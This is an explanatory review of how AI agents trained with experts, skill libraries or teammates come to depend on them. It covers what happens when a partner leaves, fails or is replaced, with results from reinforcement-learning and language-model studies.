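The best agent in more complex worlds remained dependent on the expert. Its curriculum expanded the range of tasks when CT rose above 0.85 and narrowed it when CT fell below 0.75. This kept the agent learning from the expert, but also kept it on tasks where it needed one. In an example episode where the expert bot never appeared, the agent could not solve the task. It had trained on games with more than four goals, where finding the correct order by trial and error is much harder.

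### What remains when the expert leaves

Suppose Ben has cooked beside Ana for a month and she leaves halfway through making dinner. He may remember what she was making and finish it. He may have learned to cook, so he could also make tomorrow's dinner without her. Or he may only have learned to chop when she chops. Two tests distinguish these cases in an agent.

| What the agent kept | Expert leaves partway through | Expert never appears and the solution is new |
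|---|---|---|
| Only the habit of following | Fails | Fails |
| Memory of this episode's solution | Succeeds | Fails |
| A general solo skill | Succeeds | Succeeds |

Failing alone can show a habit of following only if the agent first succeeded beside the expert. Success after the expert leaves can also be ambiguous, because an agent with a general skill might have found the solution again without remembering the demonstration. Bhoopchand and colleagues addressed this by having the expert demonstrate one of the two equally good directions. Over 1,000 trials, every correct cycle the agent completed went in the demonstrated direction. An agent working out the order afresh would probably have gone the other way some of the time.

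The agent also copied mistakes. When the bot demonstrated a wrong order and left, the agent kept following that order despite the penalties. An agent with a robust solo skill should notice the penalties and try another order. Bhoopchand and colleagues attribute the failure to training with experts that were almost always right. They add that the agent may have memorised a path through the terrain rather than the order of the goals, and suggest testing this by moving the goals when the expert leaves.

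In *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference*, Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues (2026) show that learners that follow an expert in the same way can acquire very different knowledge. Their simulated learners searched a grid of walls and rewards for ten episodes with an expert and then ten without, learning throughout. Some learners mixed their own choices with moves towards the expert. Among these, the performance of learners that stored only the value of each move collapsed when the expert left, falling below that of similar learners that had always been alone. Those that also built a model of where each move led continued to improve. A third group had raised the value of moves they saw the expert make, and their performance held steady.

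When the researchers also swapped two rewards as the expert left, the learners with a model adapted, but the performance of the followers without one collapsed again. These followers might have done better with different tuning, because the researchers tuned most of the social learners' settings for the ten episodes with an expert, and the solitary learners' for all twenty.

### How much solo practice is enough

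No experiment here establishes the minimum share of solo episodes needed to preserve the solo skill. Ndousse and colleagues tried a 75% share in one run and did not compare it with other shares. A smaller share might work if the agent can recognise when it is alone, since keeping the solo skill then barely reduces its performance beside an expert. But solo episodes might still be too rare for training to restore what the agent loses between them.

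The kind of practice matters as well as the amount. Under expert dropout, the expert is hidden for about half of each episode on average, yet the best agent still could not start alone in a new world. Continuing after a demonstration trains an agent's memory, but to learn to find a solution itself, it needs episodes in which nobody demonstrates one.

In *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024) trained agents to visit goals in a fixed sequence with an expert that was always visible in the first trial, gradually less visible in later ones, and never visible in the last. Scores tended to dip slightly in the last trial or two, which the researchers took as a sign that the agents still relied somewhat on the expert. On a simpler task, guessing the next digit in a sequence, agents trained with very accurate experts later did worse than those trained with less accurate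 ones. The researchers suggest that the very accurate experts left agents too little reason to learn for themselves. Experts that were too random did not help either, because the agents never learned to use them.

Reliance does not always develop. Ye, Tao and Jaques (2025), in *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning*, used the same kind of auxiliary loss in a survival game with 22 possible achievements. Agents that could see experts throughout averaged 15.44 achievements with the loss and 14.44 without it. Agents that could not see them also averaged 15.44, and the experts averaged only 15.84, which left little to gain from watching. This is a weak test for loss of solo ability, because the researchers compared agents trained under different conditions and did not remove the expert from an agent that had learned to use it. The invisible experts also remained in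 the world, where other agents could use their tools.

Forcing agents to explore for themselves does not always help either. *From Solo to Social Learning* (2026) compared groups of language-model agents that repeatedly chose among options with different payoffs. In some groups, agents that learned from one another tried fewer options than agents working alone. Forcing both kinds of agent to explore independently did not make the social learners reliably better than the solo ones.

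Solo practice only slightly reduced partnered performance in Ndousse and colleagues' mixed run, but it has other drawbacks. At a 75% solo share, an agent needs four times as many episodes to get the same amount of experience with experts. It also has to learn from its own mistakes. In three-goal Goal Cycle, an agent that finds the order by trial and error loses an average of 0.75 points per episode in penalties. Such mistakes do little harm in a simulation, but a robot that practises alone may break things.

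## Dependence in language-model agents trained together or with a skill library

A language-model agent can come to depend on text as well as on other agents. In skill-policy co-evolution, a model trains alongside a library of written instructions, and each is used to improve the other. Other systems train several models as a team, each with its own role. Both kinds of training can raise a model's score with its library or teammates by tens of points, but researchers seldom test the model alone afterward. In the tests that exist, dependence grew in most cases, but solo ability fell in only a few.

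### A partner made of text

In a typical system, software adds a few relevant instructions from the library, or skill bank, to the agent's prompt before the agent attempts a task. The system turns the results into new instructions, such as a reminder not to search the same place twice, and keeps those that seem to help. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model's weights as the agent works with the updated bank, and the cycle repeats. The banks can be small. SkillRL's bank for household tasks grew from 55 human-written instructions to 91. The bank in another method, ReSkill, starts empty and never holds more than eight.

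The bank and the model co-adapt, because each changes in response to the other, and in that sense the bank is a partner. But it only supplies information and never acts, unlike the builder who puts down the Stones at the river or the expert who tries out the goals in Goal Cycle. Suppose Ana writes Ben a folder of recipes and revises it according to how his dinners turn out. Ben still does all the cooking, so he will probably get better at it, though he may never memorise the oven temperatures in the folder.

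A skill bank also gives the agent little reason to shed a skill. A river-crossing agent that stopped building benefited from not using Stones, but a language model gains nothing by forgetting what the bank already contains. Adaptive loss is therefore less likely here than overwriting. The model may also never learn some things because they were always in the prompt.

### Why the final bank suits the final model

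The methods differ in how they decide which instructions to keep. SkillRL adds an instruction if it does not lower the reward on sample tasks, and never removes it. ReSkill keeps a new one only if it seems to help more than the one it would replace. Feng and colleagues reviewed eight methods and found that all of them favour whatever helps the current model. They call this cooperative acceptance and idealise it as

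S_t = the bank S in C_t with the highest J(θ_t, S)

where C_t is the set of banks the system considers in round t, θ_t is the model's current weights, and J is the success rate of that model with that bank.

They then prove that, under two assumptions, no rewrite of the final bank can improve the final model's score. A rewrite here changes the text of existing instructions without adding or removing any. The proof assumes that the last round follows the rule above exactly and that the banks considered in that round included every such rewrite. The final bank scores at least as high as every bank considered, so no rewrite scores higher.

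The proposition follows from how the system chose the bank, and doesn't show that training made the model more dependent. If a model scores 70%, 74% and 80% with three versions of a bank and the system keeps the third, switching to either of the others will lower its score, even if the model never trained with any of them. The loss from a rewrite can be zero under the proposition. The proposition also doesn't cover solo ability, because an empty bank is not one of the rewrites.

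The second assumption is unrealistic, since SkillRL does not compare each instruction with every possible rewording. Feng and colleagues present the assumptions as idealisations and test the prediction instead. At the end of training, they tried three kinds of rewrite in each of six settings, and none of the 18 combinations raised the score by more than chance variation. That agrees with the proposition, but random edits to instructions that a model has trained with would probably do more harm than good even if the proposition were false.

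A small model shows how dependence could grow. An agent guesses yes or no from two noisy signals, one carried by an instruction's meaning and the other by its exact wording. The strengths of the signals relative to their noise are a and b. If the agent weights the signals optimally, its accuracy is N(√(a + b)), where N is the cumulative normal distribution. Rewording the instruction removes the second signal but leaves its noise, so accuracy falls to N(a/√(a + b)).

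With a = 1 and b = 0, the agent is right 84% of the time before and after a rewording. If the bank's wording becomes more informative and b rises to 3, accuracy rises to 98%, but a rewording then cuts it to 69%. The agent can still use the meaning, but it also relies on the wording, which is now noise, so it does worse than if it had ignored the wording from the start.

### What happens when the instructions change

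To measure this in real systems, Feng and colleagues devised the Co-evolution Drift Audit, or CODA. It changes the bank in five ways while the model stays fixed:

- rewording the instructions without changing their meaning
- making them incomplete, or adding irrelevant material
- replacing the advice with wrong advice
- adding, removing or mixing whole instructions
- removing the bank

For example, one instruction is to cool an item in the fridge before moving it, and the misleading version is to skip the cooling. Another language model writes the new versions. In the first three tests, the agent receives the same instructions as before with only their text altered, so the system's choice of instructions cannot explain a change in the score. Two judge models compared all 190 reworded instructions in four of the settings with the originals and found no change of meaning. They also correctly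 flagged 40 deliberately altered instructions.

The audit covered four training methods. The table gives success rates at the end of training, in per cent.

| Method and tasks | Final bank | Reworded | Incomplete | Misleading | No bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillRL, household | 88.8 | 78.6 | 79.3 | 79.5 | 74.5 |
| SkillRL, online shopping | 52.4 | 51.5 | 47.4 | 51.7 | 45.9 |
| ReSkill, household | 76.9 | 64.3 | 66.6 | 65.4 | 63.3 |
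| ReSkill, science | 50.3 | 39.4 | 47.7 | 47.7 | 34.2 |
| Evolving-RL, web navigation | 25.2 | 23.2 | 20.3 | 20.4 | 15.8 |
| ARISE, competition maths | 87.4 | 82.5 | 81.5 | 80.9 | 75.3 |

The worst of the three rewrites lowered performance by 4.9 to 12.6 points, erasing 52% to 93% of the gain from the bank. In three settings, rewording did the most harm, although it left the advice intact. Rewording also changed the outcome of 13% to 23% of individual tasks, compared with 6% to 8% between two identical runs.

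Every agent did better with a misleading bank than with none, so some of the benefit of a bank may have little to do with good advice. The model has always trained with a block of instructions in its prompt, and a prompt without one may be unfamiliar, just as being alone is to an agent that has always had a partner. A misleading bank is then a little like a partner that is present but idle. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the SkillRL versions kept each instruction's title, the conditions for using it and a list of past mistakes, all of which could still help.

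Solo ability also protected the agents against bad advice. The SkillRL agent solved 74.5% of the household tasks without the bank. When given the misleading bank, it still solved nearly all of those tasks, or 71.2% of the full set.

### Six rises in dependence and one fall in solo ability

Feng and colleagues also ran the audit on checkpoints saved during training, which makes it possible to calculate the measures of loss for all six settings. These scores come from separate tests, so the final figures can differ slightly from those above.

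| Method and tasks | Success without the bank, first to last | Success with the bank, first to last | Dependence, first to last |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillRL, household | 21.7 to 73.3 | 5.2 to 88.8 | −16.5 to 15.5 |
| SkillRL, online shopping | 20.3 to 45.9 | 19.2 to 52.4 | −1.1 to 6.5 |
| ReSkill, household | 33.6 to 62.0 | 20.0 to 76.9 | −13.6 to 14.9 |
| ReSkill, science | 45.8 to 33.9 | 28.5 to 50.3 | −17.3 to 16.4 |
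| Evolving-RL, web navigation | 14.0 to 15.8 | 16.4 to 25.2 | 2.4 to 9.4 |
| ARISE, competition maths | 17.2 to 75.3 | 15.5 to 87.4 | −1.7 to 12.1 |

Dependence rose in every setting, but solo ability fell only on the science tasks. In four of the other settings, solo ability rose by at least 25 points. One would expect this when the partner provides information but doesn't act, since the agent practises every step of the task itself.

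A negative value for dependence early in training shows that the agent did badly with the final skill bank, whose instructions the system had written for a later agent, not that the bank it had at the time was hurting its performance. Only the two SkillRL series begin before any training, so the solo gains and losses in the other series leave out any change before their first measurement.

The science agent's drop in solo success looks like growing reliance on the skill bank. Between steps 60 and 180, its success without the bank fell from 45.8% to 32.6%, while its success with the bank rose from 28.5% to 49.0%. Solo success then stayed roughly level. A general collapse would have lowered both scores, as happened to the ReSkill agent on household tasks. Its success fell from 58.8% to 28.6% without the bank and from 61.0% to 26.9% with it, then recovered on both.

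Even so, the fall comes from a single training run. There was no comparable science agent trained without a bank, and nobody retrained the agent to see how quickly it could recover. It may have dropped to 33.9% because training erased knowledge or because it no longer uses that knowledge without the familiar prompt. One stretch of a training curve can also mislead. The web-navigation agent's solo success fell from 15.8% at step 19 to 11.0% at step 39 but was back at 15.8% by the end.

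The science agent's results also show that removing a partner may do less damage than changing it. At step 240, the agent succeeded on 36.4% of tasks with the final bank, 32.1% with no bank, and only 2.7% with the reworded bank. Sixty steps later, it succeeded on 40.1% with the same rewording.

Feng and colleagues argue that dependence makes an agent sensitive to such changes. Across 32 checkpoints from two settings, the more an agent's score fell when they removed its bank, the more it also fell when they damaged the bank, with a rank correlation of 0.82. Part of this correlation arises because both losses are measured from the same intact-bank score, so if chance makes that score too high, both losses look larger. Checkpoints from the same run are also not independent.

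### A weak test of what the agents missed

An agent that gained solo ability may still have gained less than it would have by training alone. The only evidence on this is the household control that Feng and colleagues trained without a bank. The comparison has two problems besides the instability of that run and the different test set-ups.

The paper gives three figures for the SkillRL agent's solo score: 57.6% in this comparison, 73.3% in the checkpoint series and 74.5% in the final audit. The control's late average of 70.6% is above the first figure but below the other two. The comparison used the bank from step 115, whereas the checkpoint series ends at step 90, so the 57.6% may come from an agent at a different stage of training.

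The other is the length of training, since the control's average comes from the end of a 150-step run. Each of the control's tests also used only 64 tasks, so a score near 70% has a standard error of almost 6 points. With one training run on each side, the data are compatible with a large loss of solo ability or with none.

### Two models that cannot swap jobs

A partner model can take over part of the work. In *Stronger-MAS*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of language models to find a route across a 10-by-10 grid. One model wrote and ran code, and the other checked the output and issued the moves. With training, the first learned to write standard search algorithms and the second to correct the results. The table gives success rates for models with 1.7 billion weights.

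| Models | Success |
|---|---|
| One untrained model, alone | 5% |
| An untrained pair | 10% |
| Two models trained alone, each tested alone | 11% and 14.5% |
| The same two models as a pair | 16% |
| A pair trained together | 96% |
| The pair trained together, with roles exchanged | 6% |

The fall from 96% to 6% shows that the two models had learned different jobs. Both models were still present when they swapped jobs, each doing work the other had trained for, so the result doesn't show whether either could work alone. To measure that, Zhao and colleagues would have had to give each jointly trained model the whole task and no partner.

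Even that test could not have found much solo loss, because the untrained model solved only 5% of the grids alone. Nearly all the ability that disappeared in the exchange was ability the pair had gained in training. A solo test could still have revealed forgone ability if it had compared each member of the pair with the models that trained alone.

Another result suggests that the knowledge did not need to be divided. Zhao and colleagues also trained one model to play both roles, and it scored 96%, compared with 97% for two specialised models on the same tests. Because the single model had learned both roles, it would presumably succeed alone if a simple program told it when to switch between them.

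The advantage of training together is harder to isolate in the rest of the study. On a set of competition maths problems, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 18.3% after training alone, and a jointly trained pair scored 57%. But an untrained pair scored 36.6%, and one member of each pair could run code, which the lone model could not. The gap between 18.3% and 57% therefore combines the effects of joint training, extra turns and the ability to run code.

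### Training alone against training in a team

In a more careful comparison, *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained three kinds of team on maths and programming problems, using models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights. In the first, a voting team, three models answer independently and a fourth picks or combines their answers. In the second, a planner directs three workers and another model writes the final answer. In the third, a generator answers and an evaluator decides whether to send the answer back. Every role earned the same reward, which depended only on the final answer.

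For each model size, they also trained one model alone and put copies of it in every role of each team. With the largest models on maths, the voting team scored 68.1% when each role had trained within the team and 71.0% when copies of the solo-trained model filled the roles. The planner and workers scored 67.9% and 76.1% in the same comparison. Only the generator and evaluator did better after training together, scoring 75.2% against 71.9%. A solo-trained model allowed a response three times as long scored 76.3% by itself.

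These results are almost the reverse of those on the grid, where two solo-trained models achieved very little when paired. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. A model that votes does the same job as a model working alone, so solo training prepares it well. But when two models must pass code and results to each other, they have to learn a skill that neither can practise alone.

Su and Wu (2026), in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?*, derive bounds on how many examples a model or team needs to learn a task. If the parts of the task are independent, the number a team needs depends on the hardest part. If the parts depend on one another, their difficulties add up and the team's advantage shrinks. Yet joint training helped most on the grid, where the roles were closely linked. The bounds also cover only the speed of learning, so they don't predict what a team member could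 do without its partners.

### A generator that waits for another turn

Zeng and colleagues graded each role's own answers, which gives a score close to a solo score. After training alongside an evaluator, the largest generator was worse than before at answering in one attempt, but much better if it could continue. The table gives success rates on maths.

| Test | 0.6 billion weights | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
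|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, one attempt | 10.1% | 25.9% | 46.1% |
| Team-trained generator, one attempt | 9.6% | 38.7% | 40.0% |
| Team-trained generator, automatic retries | 34.3% | 60.4% | 74.9% |
| Team-trained generator and its evaluator | 39.5% | 57.6% | 75.2% |
| Solo-trained model, one attempt | 31.4% | 49.9% | 66.6% |
| Solo-trained model, automatic retries | 33.3% | 55.9% | 73.3% |

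In one attempt, the largest generator had a solo loss of 6 points and scored 27 points below the solo-trained model. That model had trained somewhat longer, but the gap was still 24 points when both had trained for about 220 steps.

The reason is that 60% of the generator's first attempts were cut off at the limit of 5,120 tokens (words or pieces of words) per response. The evaluator had learned to send unfinished answers back, and the generator had learned to complete them on a later turn. When the generator finished its first attempt, its answer was almost always right.

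Zeng and colleagues then replaced the evaluator with a fixed rule that prompted the generator to continue whenever it ran out of space. The generator's success rate rose from 40.0% to 74.9%, nearly the same as with the evaluator. The generator was therefore able to succeed without a partner's judgement, but it needed something to trigger another turn.

The smallest generator did rely on its evaluator's knowledge. In one set of tests, the pair corrected 408 wrong first attempts, and in 344 of them the evaluator stated the correct answer before the generator did. Replacing the evaluator with the automatic rule lowered success by about 5 points. The same training method therefore produced only a habit of waiting in one model but reliance on a partner's work in another.

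### Voters that got worse without needing a partner

The voting teams give the cleanest test of how well agents work alone, because voters never see one another's answers. With separate weights for each role, the largest voters answered 47% of maths problems correctly before training, 59% at step 130 and 45% at step 215. A model trained alone scored 63% at about step 215. By then the voters were 2 points below their starting level and 18 points below the solo-trained model.

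In experiments with the middle-sized model, accuracy also declined when Zeng and colleagues rewarded each voter for its own answer, and even when they removed the team and trained a single role by itself. The shared reward widened the late gap but did not create it. Under a shared reward, a voter can earn the reward when its own answer is wrong, provided that the final answer is right, which weakens the incentive to be accurate.

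The training software caused much of the decline, which had looked like an effect of the partner. In each round, the software updated the voters' weights three times, once for each voter's batch of answers, but updated the role that chose between them only once. When Zeng and colleagues merged the three updates into one, the decline did not appear during the run, and the voting team finished with a higher score than the solo-trained model. Training settings also cause much of the forgetting in supervised fine-tuning.

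Zeng and colleagues trained each combination once, so small differences between teams mean little. The controls for the declining voters were also single runs with one size of model. They show that a decline can happen without a partner, but they don't rule out that partners contributed to the decline in the larger models.

### An agent that improved in a team

Working with others can also leave an agent better at acting alone. *Evolve Together, Fall into Place* (Hwang, Choi and Lee, 2026) studied teams of language-model agents that revise their own prompts, instructions and memories after each batch of tasks, while the models' weights stay fixed. One agent, the chair, receives each task, decides whether to call on the others, and submits the answer.

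The teams also revise their rules and roles. In "competitive" teams, the agent with the highest score becomes the next chair. On questions that required web research, a weak model began as chair and passed work to a stronger one. The stronger model then became chair and did most of the work itself. In "conformity" teams, only the chair decides how to change the team. In one that answered questions about large bodies of code, a planner serving as chair removed the role that wrote the solutions and took over its work.

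Hwang and colleagues compared these agents with the same model after it had revised its instructions alone. The table shows the two cases they highlight and two others, with the method of revision in brackets.

| Tasks and team | Success after developing alone | Success after developing in a team | Agents active per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web research, competition (SkillOpt) | 49.2% | 74.2% | 1.38 |
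| Web research, competition (Meta-Team) | 52.5% | 63.3% | 1.01 |
| Code questions, conformity (SkillOpt) | 74.4% | 87.2% | 1.00 |
| Code questions, conformity (MemRL) | 76.8% | 56.2% | 1.17 |

The last column shows that the leading agent often worked without its teammates, although the researchers did not remove them for this comparison. In the third row, one agent handled each task, so this was a solo test in practice, even though the team's rules stayed in its prompt. The second row is nearly a solo test too, with a gain of about 11 points. The first row has the largest gain but is less conclusive, because the agent sometimes called on a teammate.

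On these figures, forgone solo ability was negative in the first three rows. The agent had learned something in the team that it had not learned working alone. Part of the difference arose because the lone agents learned so little. On the web questions, SkillOpt adopts a revised set of instructions only if it clearly improves the score on separate test questions. It rejected all four revisions from the lone agent but accepted two of four from the agent in the team.

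Speed may explain some of the gain on the code questions. Each task had a 15-minute limit, and an unfinished answer counted as a failure. Before any revision, the lone model ran out of time on 12.8% of these tasks, compared with 4.4% for the planner that had developed in a team. If the lone model was still as slow after its revisions, the time limit could account for about 8 points of the 13-point gap between them.

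The fourth row shows that having one agent take over doesn't guarantee an improvement. With a method that stores memories of past tasks, the planner again did most of the work, but it scored 21 points below the model that had developed alone. Hwang and colleagues ran each evolution only once, so they can't say how often a team would produce a strong or weak leader.

Because the weights stay fixed, overwriting cannot explain any of these differences. An agent's new abilities and its new dependence are both in the text given to the model. A stricter solo test would keep the agent's own instructions and memories, remove its teammates and every note and rule about them, and repeat the same tasks.

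## What happens when a partner changes or disappears

An agent can lose a partner's help because the partner has left, stopped working, or been replaced by another agent. Partner removal covers both absence and failure, but the two need separate tests because a failed partner may still block a doorway, hold a tool the agent needs, or look as if it is about to help. For example, Ben may start cooking if Ana moves out, but wait for dinner as usual if she is ill in bed. Partner replacement raises a different problem because the new partner works but may not fit the agent's habits.

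### Solo ability and working with strangers

An agent can work with an unfamiliar partner even if it can't do the task alone. In the river-crossing task, an exploiter that cannot build a bridge will score 1.0 with any reliable builder. Some tasks can't be done alone at all. In the card game Hanabi, for example, players see everyone's cards except their own and rely on one another's hints.

Even an agent that can act alone can fail with a partner. Agent B could build bridges by itself but failed beside F, much as two skilled drivers will crash if one keeps to the left and the other to the right.

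*On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) gives an example in which even complete knowledge of the task is not enough. The table shows the agent's payoff in each round of a repeated game.

| | Partner plays 1 | Partner plays 2 | Partner plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent plays 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Agent plays 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

One possible partner plays 1 for as long as the agent does, but switches to 3 forever if the agent ever plays 2. Another follows the same rule with 1 and 2 swapped. An agent that knew which partner it had would earn an average of 2 per round. If it doesn't know, it has to guess on its first move, and a wrong guess leaves it with 1 per round from then on, so the best average it can guarantee is 1.5.

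These partners are unusually unforgiving, but Loftin and Oliehoek also prove a result for forgiving partners, with whom the agent can commit to a strategy at any point and still earn that strategy's full long-run payoff. Even so, no learning algorithm can do as well as the best fixed strategy against every such partner, and in large games the shortfall can approach half the maximum payoff. The proof constructs a partner to defeat each algorithm, so it doesn't show that ordinary partners are this difficult.

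### Testing every combination

Cross-play measures how well agents work with partners they did not train with. Researchers train several pairs separately, usually with the same method but different random starting points, and then test every combination of partners. Suppose three pairs of warehouse robots (A1 with B1, A2 with B2, and A3 with B3) learn to pack orders. The table shows how many orders in 100 each combination packs correctly, and an extra column shows how many each A robot packs correctly alone.

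| | With B1 | With B2 | With B3 | Alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 90 | 30 | 20 | 80 |
| A2 | 20 | 90 | 30 | 10 |
| A3 | 85 | 85 | 90 | 10 |

The diagonal holds the pairs that trained together, which average 90. The other six combinations average 45, so the proportional loss from changing partners is (90 − 45)/90, or 50%.

That average hides large differences between the three robots. A1 scores 80 alone but averages only 25 with strangers, so replacing its partner would lower its score more than removing the partner would. A3 averages 85 with strangers but scores 10 alone. A2 does badly in both cases and needs B2 in particular. All three score 90 with their usual partners, so testing them only in those teams would not reveal these differences.

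Another column could show each robot beside a partner that is switched on but idle. The role exchange in *Stronger-MAS* was a different test, because the two models swapped jobs but stayed paired with each other.

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) introduced an early version of this test, the joint policy correlation matrix, in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. They trained pairs of agents in simple grid games, including laser tag, where an agent scores by hitting the other twice with a beam. When agents played opponents from other training runs, their combined score fell by 34.2% on one map, 62.5% on a second and 71.7% on a third. (The averages printed for the second map imply about 61%.) The loss grew as the maps became larger and the agents could see less of them.

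Laser tag is a contest, so these losses show that agents had fitted their play to one opponent, not that teamwork had broken down. The loss was only 0.3% in an apple-collecting game where the agents interacted little, and 2.2% in the game Pathfind, where both agents score when both reach their destinations. Each Pathfind agent depends completely on having a partner, yet almost any competent partner will do. An agent can therefore depend on having a partner without depending on a particular one, and cross-play measures only the second kind of dependence.

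### Cooperating without preparation

Ad hoc teamwork is the problem of building an agent that can cooperate with unfamiliar teammates without first training with them or agreeing on a plan. Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research*, add that the agent cannot change how its teammates behave and that everyone shares a common goal. Peter Stone and colleagues, who first posed the challenge, required only that the teammates be "individually capable of contributing", which is a much weaker condition than being able to finish the task alone. Zero-shot coordination is the special case in which all the agents receive the same reward.

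Agents struggle with new partners mainly because agents trained together settle on arbitrary conventions, such as which of them fetches the onions. Overcooked V2 is a version of the cooking game designed to test coordination with strangers. In one of its kitchens, agents trained by ordinary self-play, meaning with copies of themselves, averaged 145 points with their own partners. With partners from other training runs they averaged −81, which is probably worse than they would have scored by doing nothing.

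*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, November 2026) reported much better results. Language models had two hours to write a program that would play well with unknown partners. A model could not see the programs from other runs, but it could test its own program with copies or with practice partners it wrote itself. The finished program ran without further help from the model. In the same kitchen, programs by Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 174 points with copies of themselves and 172 with programs from the model's other runs. Programs written by language models had the highest cross-play scores in all six kitchens tested, and programs by different models generally worked well together too.

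When the researchers told the models to maximise the score with copies instead, more capable models wrote programs that scored higher with copies but dropped more points when paired with programs from other runs. Shared knowledge may also help programs from different runs work together, since every run of a model starts from the same training. But GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six kitchens, and its programs still beat all the earlier methods in cross-play, so it is unlikely to have simply memorised solutions.

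In Hanabi, where the maximum score is 25, results depended heavily on which unfamiliar partner the agent played with. Two kinds of test partner were bots, one trained on records of human games and the other programmed to follow conventions that human players use.

| Method | With its own partner | With partners from other runs | With bots trained on human games | With the bot that follows human conventions |
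|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 24.5 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 4.0 |
| Self-play with a large entropy bonus | 24.5 | 24.4 | 11.6 | 4.4 |
| Fable 5.1's program | 20.6 | 19.5 | 19.3 | 14.9 |
| Fable 5.1's program, with the conventions explained | 21.8 | 20.8 | 18.2 | 20.3 |
| Self-play guided by that program | 24.3 | 24.0 | 21.0 | 21.7 |

A large entropy bonus almost eliminated the drop in score when agents from different training runs played together, but these agents did no better than ordinary self-play agents when paired with the bots trained on human games. They had learned little beyond how to cooperate with agents trained the same way. Explaining the human conventions to Fable 5.1 raised its program's score with the bot that follows them from 14.9 to 20.3. The most successful approach was to train a neural network by self-play while also rewarding it for matching the program's moves.

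Other recent work tests how far cross-play results extend. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) varied the implementation details of Other-Play, a method that discourages arbitrary conventions. It found that pairing agents from different training runs, the usual test, was a reasonable substitute for pairing agents from different implementations. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), though, agents trained with most earlier methods did substantially worse when their partners were trained with a different method. *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library for comparing ad hoc teamwork methods, uses separate sets of teammates for training, choosing settings and final testing to guard against accidental familiarity.

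### A partner that stops working

*Coach-Assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Unexpected Crashed Agents* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) studied partner failure using two agents on a 10-by-10 grid, which had 20 steps to touch two buttons. The team lost 1 point per step and gained 5 per button. One pair trained with QMIX, a standard method for teams that share a reward. Another trained with QMIX and simulated crashes, in which an agent stayed still for the whole episode. The training program made crashes more frequent when the team was doing well and less frequent when it was doing badly.

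Both pairs finished the task when neither agent crashed. When one agent crashed, the remaining QMIX agent went straight to the button near it and then wandered without touching the other button. The agent trained with crashes touched its own button and went on to the second.

An agent in this task sees only its own position, so it can't tell whether its partner has crashed. It doesn't need to know, because the episode ends once both buttons have been touched, and heading for the second button does no harm even if the partner is working. An agent trained with QMIX had no incentive to learn this because its partner normally touched the second button. The agents learned from scratch, so the QMIX agent had probably never learned to finish alone, and its failure is evidence that it never gained the ability rather than that it lost it. The agents and buttons also started in the same places every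 time, so the result clearly demonstrates the problem on one small map but doesn't measure how common it is.

The researchers then tested teams in battles from the computer game StarCraft II, where a crashed unit acts at random instead of standing still. The table gives win rates when each unit has a 1% or 10% chance of crashing.

| Battle | QMIX, 1% | QMIX, 10% | Trained with crashes, 1% | Trained with crashes, 10% |
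|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Stalkers against 5 Zealots | 67.0% | 56.9% | 88.6% | 79.2% |
| 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots on each side | 85.3% | 43.6% | 88.0% | 51.7% |
| 8 Marines against 5 Zealots | 94.1% | 71.6% | 94.2% | 81.1% |
| 8 Stalkers against 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots | 88.6% | 68.6% | 93.9% | 71.3% |

Teams trained with crashes always won more often, but not necessarily because they coped better with crashes. With three Stalkers and a 1% crash rate, only about 3% of battles include a crash, far too few to explain a lead of 22 points. Raising the rate to 10% lowered both teams' win rates by about the same amount, 10 points for QMIX and 9 for the team trained with crashes. Training with crashes seems to have mostly made this team better at the battle in general. The results with Marines are better evidence of robustness, because the two teams were level at 1% and the higher crash rate lowered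 QMIX's win rate by 22.5 points but the other team's by only 13.1.

Agents may find it easier to handle a partner's disappearance when they can see it. Lamenza, Olivieri de Souza and Endler (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-UAV Data Harvesting Under Variable Team Sizes*, trained simulated drones to collect data from ground sensors. A drone that failed was gone for the rest of the mission, and its teammates immediately stopped receiving its position. Drones trained in teams of various sizes performed about equally well at all the failure rates tested. Adding failures to their training brought no consistent further benefit.

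The likely reason is that losing a teammate is much like starting with a smaller team, which the remaining agents had already practised. In the researchers' earlier work, drones trained in teams of one fixed size did well in teams at least that large. The button-pressing agents had no such signal, so they needed a policy that would work whether or not their partner was working.

### Replacing one member of a language-model team

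A replacement can disrupt a team even when it is more capable than the original. In *TeamTR* (2026), Xie, Liu and colleagues trained three language models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights as a team, then replaced the smallest with a newer 8-billion-weight model. The team's score on a set of competition maths problems immediately fell by 18%, then gradually recovered with further training.

To prevent the drop, Xie and colleagues first trained the new model to imitate the old one in 500 situations taken from the team's conversations. They stopped when the two models' outputs were similar enough, then resumed normal training. This largely eliminated the drop. It also led to better final results after the same amount of training following the swap, with reported gains of 27% on the maths problems and 24% on another reasoning test. Restarting the team's training from scratch was less effective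 for the same amount of training.

The method suits planned upgrades better than sudden losses because it needs the old model, or at least a record of what that model wrote. The paper's mathematical guarantee covers only the training after the replacement. The 18% drop shows how much the team relied on its old member's habits. It does not show how much solo ability any model had lost, because the researchers did not test the models individually.

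### Does losing solo ability matter?

The argument that it matters has four premises:

1. Training with partners rarely includes their absence.
2. Agents in use do sometimes lose their partners.
3. Ordinary team scores do not show which agents would then fail.
4. Several agents may fail together.

If all four are true, a system can seem reliable throughout testing and then break down widely when one part of it disappears.

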